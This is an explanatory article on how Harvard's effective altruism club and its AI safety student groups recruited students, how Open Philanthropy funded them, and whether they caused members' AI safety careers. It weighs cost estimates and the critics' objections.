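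In that post she explained why she no longer considers herself an effective altruist. She believes that technical safety work will matter only once an outside regulator has stopped companies from making AI more powerful, and that the movement has become too close to those companies to see this. Elsewhere on the forum, Elmore wrote that "EA AI Safety is a talent program for Anthropic." She argues that safety researchers learn skills that are most in demand at the leading companies, so many end up working there whatever they first intended.

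The Harvard careers partly support her view. Kuhn and Marks both went to Anthropic, and O'Keefe spent years at OpenAI. But Davies tests companies' models for a government, Jurkovic tests them for a nonprofit, and Casper refuses to work for large technology companies.

Elmore also accuses Open Philanthropy of rejecting a pause in 2023 to serve Anthropic's interests, but she offers no evidence of that motive in the post. Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023) reported that the wife and brother-in-law of Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, had co-founded Anthropic. That was a potential conflict of interest, but it doesn't establish why the funder turned her down, since it could have doubted the strategy itself.

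One commenter on her post attributed the dispute to a few uncertain estimates: how well a pause movement would work, how much useful safety work people can do inside AI companies, and how likely a catastrophe is. Elmore answered that the disagreement was deeper, because effective altruists assume they must stay on good terms with the companies. She also thinks they wrongly treat her campaign as all or nothing, when a movement that never wins a full pause could still make weaker measures easier to pass. Another commenter agreed with her on that point, but asked what PauseAI had achieved and at what cost.

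Levin's views on regulation differ widely from those of another former Harvard organiser. He outlined a compromise under which governments would leave AI mostly alone while its effects resembled those of the early internet, require evaluations before release, and regulate aggressively once a model showed catastrophic abilities. The plan works only if those abilities arrive late enough for the evaluations to detect them. Levin thought AI would probably automate the easiest 15% or so of existing work before it enabled amateurs to far surpass today's experts at making biological weapons, though he conceded that the order could be different. A pause would not depend on that order, but it would give up or delay the benefits his compromise is meant to keep.

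### How HAIST became an institution

HAIST had about 15 members at the start of autumn 2022. Little is public about the later work of Fiona Pollack, who founded it with Davies, so it is unclear whether she stayed in the field.

Within three months the organisers had turned that one reading group into two large organisations, HAIST and MIT AI Alignment (MAIA). Most of their effort went into the 13 introductory reading groups that Marks organised, but *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* also describes:

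- two weekly AI governance fellowships, in which 14 of the 15 participants were still taking part near the end of term;
- a research programme that paired 20 students with mentors in AI safety or governance;
- a group at MIT on the science of deep learning, with about eight active participants;
- two retreats, run by Levin and Jeyapragasan, that drew 85 different people, including guests from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Open Philanthropy.

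Several participants at each retreat said they had become significantly more likely to work on AI alignment or a related field. The organisers considered the retreats unusually effective. However, they had invited many of their most engaged students, and intentions stated at the end of a retreat may not last.

The organisers were more confident about recruitment. They kept HAIST's emphasis on the technical problem and asked well-connected students to message their friends about the programmes. They also rewrote the introductory course, expanding it from seven 90-minute meetings to ten two-hour meetings that included time to read. If groups that met early in the week got little from a text, the organisers replaced it before the later groups met.

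More than a dozen organisers each worked over ten hours a week, several of them mostly full time. The group could meet at an office near Harvard, which also made it easier for newcomers to talk to researchers. MAIA, which had no office and started later, lost more of its participants. The organisers listed these differences as possible causes but had not worked out which mattered.

They also thought they had spent too much time on beginners and left experienced members with too little to do. The research programme started only in late October, so most students did little research. One organiser said in the comments on the update that the projects were mostly for learning, and that he had told students some were unlikely to be useful for alignment.

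In December 2022, Levin, Davies, Jeyapragasan and a fourth organiser announced the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. It would support the student groups, run a machine learning bootcamp over the winter and hire full-time staff, so that the work would depend less on students with classes to attend. Open Philanthropy has since funded it to run both groups' programmes.

With other members of Stanford's EA group, Jeyapragasan founded the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and helped to start MATS, the research training programme, before setting up AI safety programmes at Harvard and MIT. HAIST's growth therefore owed something to people and methods from Stanford. Jeyapragasan, one of the people most responsible for that growth, later left AI safety, and Stanford EA's *Meet the Team* now lists Jeyapragasan at Civitech, working on strengthening democracy.

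The Anchorage Daily News reported that by July 2023 about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe had similar groups, many led by students whom Open Philanthropy paid. Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who taught a course on human extinction, told the newspaper that the movement's online forums bypassed expert review and created an "alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out". That criticism applies less to HAIST, where doctoral students led most of the reading groups, than to groups that relied on forum posts and inexperienced leaders.

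By early 2024, HAIST had become the AI Safety Student Team (AISST), with about 60 undergraduate and graduate members and a donor-funded office in Harvard Square, according to Harvard Magazine's *Strategic Planning*. Harvard had not yet recognised it as a student organisation. The group used interesting problems to recruit students, but a moral argument changed its director's plans. He told the magazine that he had expected to go into academia until another member argued that people with his abilities had a duty to work on AI safety, which he now planned to do.

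Jurkovic, HCEA's president in 2023, was deputy director of the AI Safety Student Team (AISST) by 2024 and interned that summer at METR, where he now works. He is the clearest case of a member moving from the undergraduate club through the safety team to a job in the field. *AISST's 2024 Summer in Research* (2024) credits members with more than 24 papers and policy works from that summer, including a College student's proposal that large AI projects should need a regulator's permission to develop and deploy a model. The total is a poor measure of what the group's students produced, because it includes several papers by Marks, who had already joined Anthropic, and three on medical scans by a postdoctoral researcher.

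AISST runs an eight-week policy fellowship every semester and holds weekend retreats with MAIA for students, professors and professionals, according to MAIA's *Get Involved*. The law school's careers guide now lists AISST's introductory fellowships alongside established programmes in law and policy.

The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) is still the parent organisation of AISST and MAIA, but it also recruits well beyond them. Its *Apply Now CBAI Spring Research Fellowship in AI Safety* describes a full-time fellowship in 2026 with room for up to 15 people, each with a mentor and support from research managers. *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)* lists a nine-week version with a $10,000 stipend and free housing for people from elsewhere. CBAI has also advertised for someone to start a fellowship on AI and biosecurity, in its *Program Lead, AIxBio*.

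Some of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's first summer fellows joined Redwood Research or Goodfire, an interpretability company, and others had papers accepted at a leading machine learning conference, according to the initiative's notice *Fellowship Operations Associate*. The notice doesn't include how many found such jobs or how many had studied at Harvard.

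## Did the club cause these careers?

HCEA probably caused few of these careers on its own. Most of the people whose histories are public cared about doing good, or about AI, before they joined a Harvard group. Several credit the groups with more limited help, such as introducing them to people in the field, teaching them skills or pressing them to apply for things. That help may have decided some careers and only sped up others, but there is too little public data to say how many fall into each group.

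### A funnel for a committed few

The organisers did set out to change students' careers. In his 2018–19 plan for the university-wide group, O'Keefe argued that most of a student group's value comes from "Core EAs", whom he defined roughly as people who give EA considerations at least 80% of the weight when they choose a career. He thought the main EA organisations needed skilled people more than money. In a survey by 80,000 Hours, organisations said they would want about $250,000 to give up their latest junior hire for three years. O'Keefe concluded that the group should almost always put its resources into career changes and spend less effort on donation pledges.

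The plan takes its method, a funnel, from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports EA groups. Introductory talks and student fairs first introduce newcomers to EA. O'Keefe wanted to attract people from subjects that had already produced committed members, such as philosophy, computer science, economics and biology. Interested students then meet one to one with an organiser, who can explain the ideas carefully, suggest reading, befriend them and begin to judge how reliable they are. Those who commit get introductions, career planning and a social life that makes them more likely to stay, though O'Keefe admitted he had no solid model for this last stage. Following CEA, he cared more about getting a few people through the whole funnel than about moving everyone along one step.

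Commenting on a draft, Elmore asked whether the group was "just a feeder for EA orgs" or should also encourage creative thinking about how to do good. She worried that concentrating on a core made EA look like a secret society. She remembered Harvard's groups as strongest when they held many public events and developed their core organisers behind the scenes. O'Keefe replied that creative thinking fitted his definition of a Core EA, which didn't require following one of 80,000 Hours' priority careers. He added that a student group might give less orthodox advice than 80,000 Hours because it knew its members better. He agreed that public work had value but ranked it lower. His own history gives Elmore's view some support, because he became committed through pledge work on global poverty, which his plan cut back.

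O'Keefe was writing for the university-wide group, so his plan doesn't show what the undergraduates intended. But in 2023 one of HCEA's Arete chairs similarly described the club's main purpose to Scott and Wall-Feng as "getting high-potential individuals into careers" that address these problems.

### What the grants paid for

Open Philanthropy directly funded organising at Harvard through four grants. In February 2022 it recommended $75,000 for Fiona Pollack's work organising the EA community there. A $250,000 grant let CEA rent and refurbish a temporary office for HAIST for one year. Open Philanthropy also recommended $151,678 for CBAI to lease office space for the team and, in November 2023, another $550,000 to CBAI for HAIST's education and outreach.

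These awards don't overlap, because the two office grants went to different organisations and the $550,000 was a separate award for programmes. Together they come to $1,026,678. Only Pollack's $75,000 was for EA organising, and with the funder's approval she spent about $14,000 of it on HAIST, mostly on software and workshop accommodation. About 93% of the total was for the safety team from the start, so the total is a poor guide to what HCEA itself achieved.

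The true total is higher. Three Harvard students, including Davies, received Open Philanthropy's University Organizer Fellowship in autumn 2022. That round gave $3.1 million to 116 people, an average of about $27,000 each, but the Harvard students' amounts aren't public. Davies regarded his as an hourly wage, since he had quit other jobs to build HAIST. Open Philanthropy gave CBAI $387,741 for work that included the Harvard and MIT student groups, and in October 2024 it added $1.17 million for both groups' running costs. Neither grant has a public breakdown between the two universities.

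Open Philanthropy recommended a much larger sum, $8.875 million over five years, for an office in Harvard Square where about 50 people from EA-affiliated organisations and related projects could work. Good Ventures' *Effective Ventures Foundation USA* records a $7.64 million award for the same office in April 2023. It is unclear whether this award added to the first or replaced it. Levin told Scott and Wall-Feng that CEA had signed a lease, learned that the grant was under review, and was trying to sublet the space. Students would have had some meeting rooms there, but counting the office funding as student-group money would inflate the total many times over.

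Levin justified spending on this scale by arguing that some problems lack people far more than they lack money, and that AI safety is an extreme example. He asked how to "convert between the two", then corrected himself because he didn't want to suggest that organisers were just looking for ways to use up spare money. He compared spending on retreats with companies' spending on recruitment. He had written on the EA Forum that the right setting could speed up people's commitment to EA by as much as 100 times, but this was an organiser's estimate rather than a measurement.

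In 2022, part of an Open Philanthropy grant paid for a retreat for Arete fellows and the university-wide group at Essex Woods, a venue north of Boston that charges about $5,000 a night. At GiveWell's estimate of $7 per child, one night's fee would have protected about 700 children from malaria. People objected to retreats like this, and a former Arete fellow asked what was effective about spending so much on space, food and socials. The organisers knew the spending looked odd, and asked on their feedback form how uncomfortable it had made people.

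Levin's advice on retreats also raised the question of pressure. He recommended plenty of one-to-one time and a "structured vulnerable/emotional thing", and thought most of the important thinking at a retreat was social and emotional. He denied that this was manipulation, because he thought retreats gave people time to move towards values they already wanted to live by. If he is right, retreats mostly work on people who were already sympathetic.

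### Interests that came before the club

Kuhn heard Peter Singer speak at his high school when he was 15. He told Pablo that he and his friends ignored Singer because they decided that anyone with his views who didn't live in a cardboard box must be a hypocrite. An online essay about efficient charity later led Kuhn to GiveWell, and by his last year of school he was expressing views close to EA without knowing the term. At Harvard he found the club through people he met at local meetups for readers of LessWrong, a forum about rationality. Jurkovic discovered EA in the comments under a YouTube video about veganism, during a gap year before he moved from Croatia to Harvard. Davies told The Harvard Crimson that he came to AI risk through his own machine learning research.

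A student who arrives with EA views may still need a club to interest them in AI. Kuhn's early views, for instance, were about charity. But he moved to Anthropic years after leaving the club, so it's hard to see much of its influence in that decision.

The groups also looked for people who were likely to enter the field anyway. O'Keefe's funnel partly selects for dedication and reliability, and HAIST asked that members already be considering a career in alignment. The Arete chair thought Harvard and MIT had done most of the vetting for ambition before any organiser met a student. A group that recruits this way would have impressive alumni even if it taught them nothing. Jurkovic seems to have seen a related problem in December 2022, when he suggested that students who wanted to build EA communities consider going somewhere other than Harvard, where plenty of people were already doing it.

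The case for the undergraduate club's influence is stronger with Casper, who built the Arete Fellowship, though public accounts don't establish whether the club led him to AI safety research. Nadeau got to know Casper in college and learned practical machine learning skills through him. The club may therefore have had some of its effect through its former organisers, including on people with no recorded role in HCEA.

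### What former students and surveys credit

Nadeau gave that account to Asya for *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Asya works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds this kind of recruitment and training. Nadeau had believed since high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that it mattered how it went, but he didn't know anyone was working on the problem. A contact he made in college led to an invitation to a small workshop in California. Someone he met there offered him a job teaching at Redwood Research's machine learning bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. He went for three days, stayed for six weeks, and then became an intern. He called the workshop "extremely random", but said that meeting Harvard's AI safety community had been "really counterfactual".

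Two other HAIST members gave similar accounts. Adam Kaufman, now at Redwood, had long thought superintelligence would be frightening but didn't expect it in his lifetime. He joined a HAIST reading group, made most of his close friends there, and met Redwood's Buck Shlegeris at a retreat. He thinks their conversation probably got him his current job. Gabriel Wu, who later directed HAIST and now works on alignment at OpenAI, received a copy of *The Precipice* as a first-year student and joined a group of seven to ten people who discussed existential risk in a dining hall. He credits students who kept pushing him to apply for programmes.

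These accounts are fairly good evidence that the groups affected careers, because each describes a specific step that might not have happened otherwise. They give little indication of how often this happens, because Asya chose people whose work seemed valuable and acknowledges cherry-picking them to some extent. All three credit HAIST or Harvard's wider AI safety community, and none mentions HCEA by name.

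The funder's survey covers many more people. In 2023 Asya's team asked 329 people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on global catastrophic risks to name the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list of options. University groups came first, with 82 people (25%), ahead of 80,000 Hours with 66 (20%). Sixty percent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding.

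Asya lists several weaknesses in the survey. The team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do this kind of recruitment, and people may have thought of funded programmes because the funder was asking. The answers mostly concern 2020 to 2022. They cover university groups in general, with no separate figure for Harvard, and leave out people who joined a group and then did something else. Someone who named a group among their top four influences might have chosen the same career without it. The funder also isn't neutral, since it paid for Harvard's groups and later hired Levin and Nadeau.

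A group may also bring forward a decision someone would have made anyway. Catherine Brewer, who was in Oxford's EA group and now works at Coefficient Giving, guessed that being around people who were thinking about AI safety made her take it seriously perhaps six months sooner. Ten effects of that size would add up to five years of work, far less than ten careers.

### What one extra career might cost

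Suppose the four grants preceded ten careers in AI safety. The ten is an assumption for the sake of illustration. If G is the money spent, N the number of careers and s the share that would not have happened without the groups, then

cost per career caused = G / (N × s)

| Careers caused, out of ten | Cost per career caused |
|---|---|
| 10 | about $103,000 |
| 5 | about $205,000 |
| 1 | about $1.03 million |

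The answer varies tenfold depending on s, which nobody has measured. The same calculation works if the club only made people more likely to enter the field. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* does something similar for BlueDot Impact, whose AI safety courses have reached more than 7,000 people. Nearly 1,000 of them now work full time in the field. If the courses made each of them about 10% more likely to join, which is also an assumption, BlueDot caused the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. With a similar share at Harvard, the cost would be near the bottom row of the table.

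The money also came too late for many of the best-known alumni. Kuhn and Casper had graduated before Pollack received the first grant. More than half of the total arrived in November 2023, when Levin and Nadeau were already working for the funder. A fair estimate would compare each grant with the students who were there to benefit from it.

Whether $205,000 would be a good price depends on how easily employers could have found someone else. OllieBase, who works at CEA, reports a 2024 survey that asked leaders of EA organisations how much money would make up for hiring their second choice for a job instead of their first. The average was $50,737 for a junior post and $455,278 for a senior one. On those figures, $205,000 would be too much for a single junior hire and cheap for a senior one, though a career usually includes several jobs. Few people answered the survey, and one commenter pointed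 out that employers who want applicants have a reason to say that good ones are hard to replace.

The missing share can't be worked out from a list of successful alumni. OllieBase also listed more than a dozen former members of Warwick's EA group, including researchers at GovAI and Oxford and a member of Open Philanthropy's leadership team. But OllieBase wasn't sure these people would credit the group at all, and didn't think Warwick had done unusually well. If other universities have similar lists, Harvard's is less remarkable than it looks.

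To estimate how many of these careers the groups caused, one would need to know how many members they had and what share of similar non-members entered AI safety. Suppose the groups had 500 members and ten of them entered the field, a rate of 2%. If 1% of similar non-members also did, the groups would have caused about five of the ten careers. If 2% did, the groups would have caused none. If the groups had only 100 members and the rate among non-members was 1%, they would have caused about nine.

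HCEA's membership is uncertain. In 2023 Jurkovic guessed that it had between 20 and 50 regular participants, with dozens more in its introductory fellowships and hundreds on its mailing lists. HAIST then had 35 members and about 50 fellows, and some people were in both groups. Early Arete classes were competitive, so if the club kept its application records, someone could compare the careers of students who narrowly got in with those of students who narrowly missed out. The study would be small, but it would be better evidence than a collection of success stories.

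### What critics think the recruitment costs

80,000 Hours warns that field-builders may also steer students into work that is less useful than their other options, or even harmful, and may put capable people off with a bad first impression. It thinks these outcomes are much rarer than the good ones, because most field-building prompts people to think about their options, and people tend to notice advice that doesn't suit them. But it concedes that nobody can check this very well, because people who never get involved are hard to survey.

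One drawback at Harvard was a narrower club. One member found it "only focused on longtermism and AI" and decided after a semester that it was not their community. Someone in the club persuaded them to look again, and they went on to lead a study of lead exposure in poorer countries with an outside charity. Others may have left without anyone persuading them to stay. Another student told Scott and Wall-Feng that he loved poetry and thought there should be poets, but he planned to study computer science and linguistics because he didn't think poetry would do people enough good.

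The membership was also skewed. In a 2020 survey of EA Forum members, 76% were white and 71% were male. HCEA kept no demographic records, but one Arete chair said she was the only woman leading a section, and her co-chair said applicants tended to be male. He suggested that men who had done the fellowship mostly told their male friends about it. He also thought the club was no more white and Asian than Harvard as a whole, and said it was working on the gender gap. Jurkovic blamed the imbalance partly on the scientific fields EA draws from. That may be true, but O'Keefe had proposed recruiting from some of those fields. He also favoured some broad outreach for the sake of diversity.

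The 2026 dispute over EA's closeness to AI companies is about where this recruitment leads. Elmore, who asked in 2018 whether Harvard's group was a feeder for EA organisations, now accuses the movement of feeding Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours, other critics think the AI safety field has sped up AI by advertising AI's economic potential, or has made political agreement harder by associating safety with liberal politics. It replies that people who think most current safety work is harmful can still recruit for the parts they support.

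Asya accepts that recruitment has sometimes misrepresented ideas, alienated possible allies or given power to the wrong people. Asya also counts the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, among the movement's serious failures. Asya's best guess is that the benefits have still been much larger, but the post mostly leaves out the arguments against that view. Asya also argues that many recent hires at large organisations, including Anthropic's safety teams, would do more good by founding or joining groups that train others. So at least one of the funder's staff would like some people to leave the companies. But Elmore's complaint is about where people actually go, and Wu joined OpenAI after several people convinced him to.
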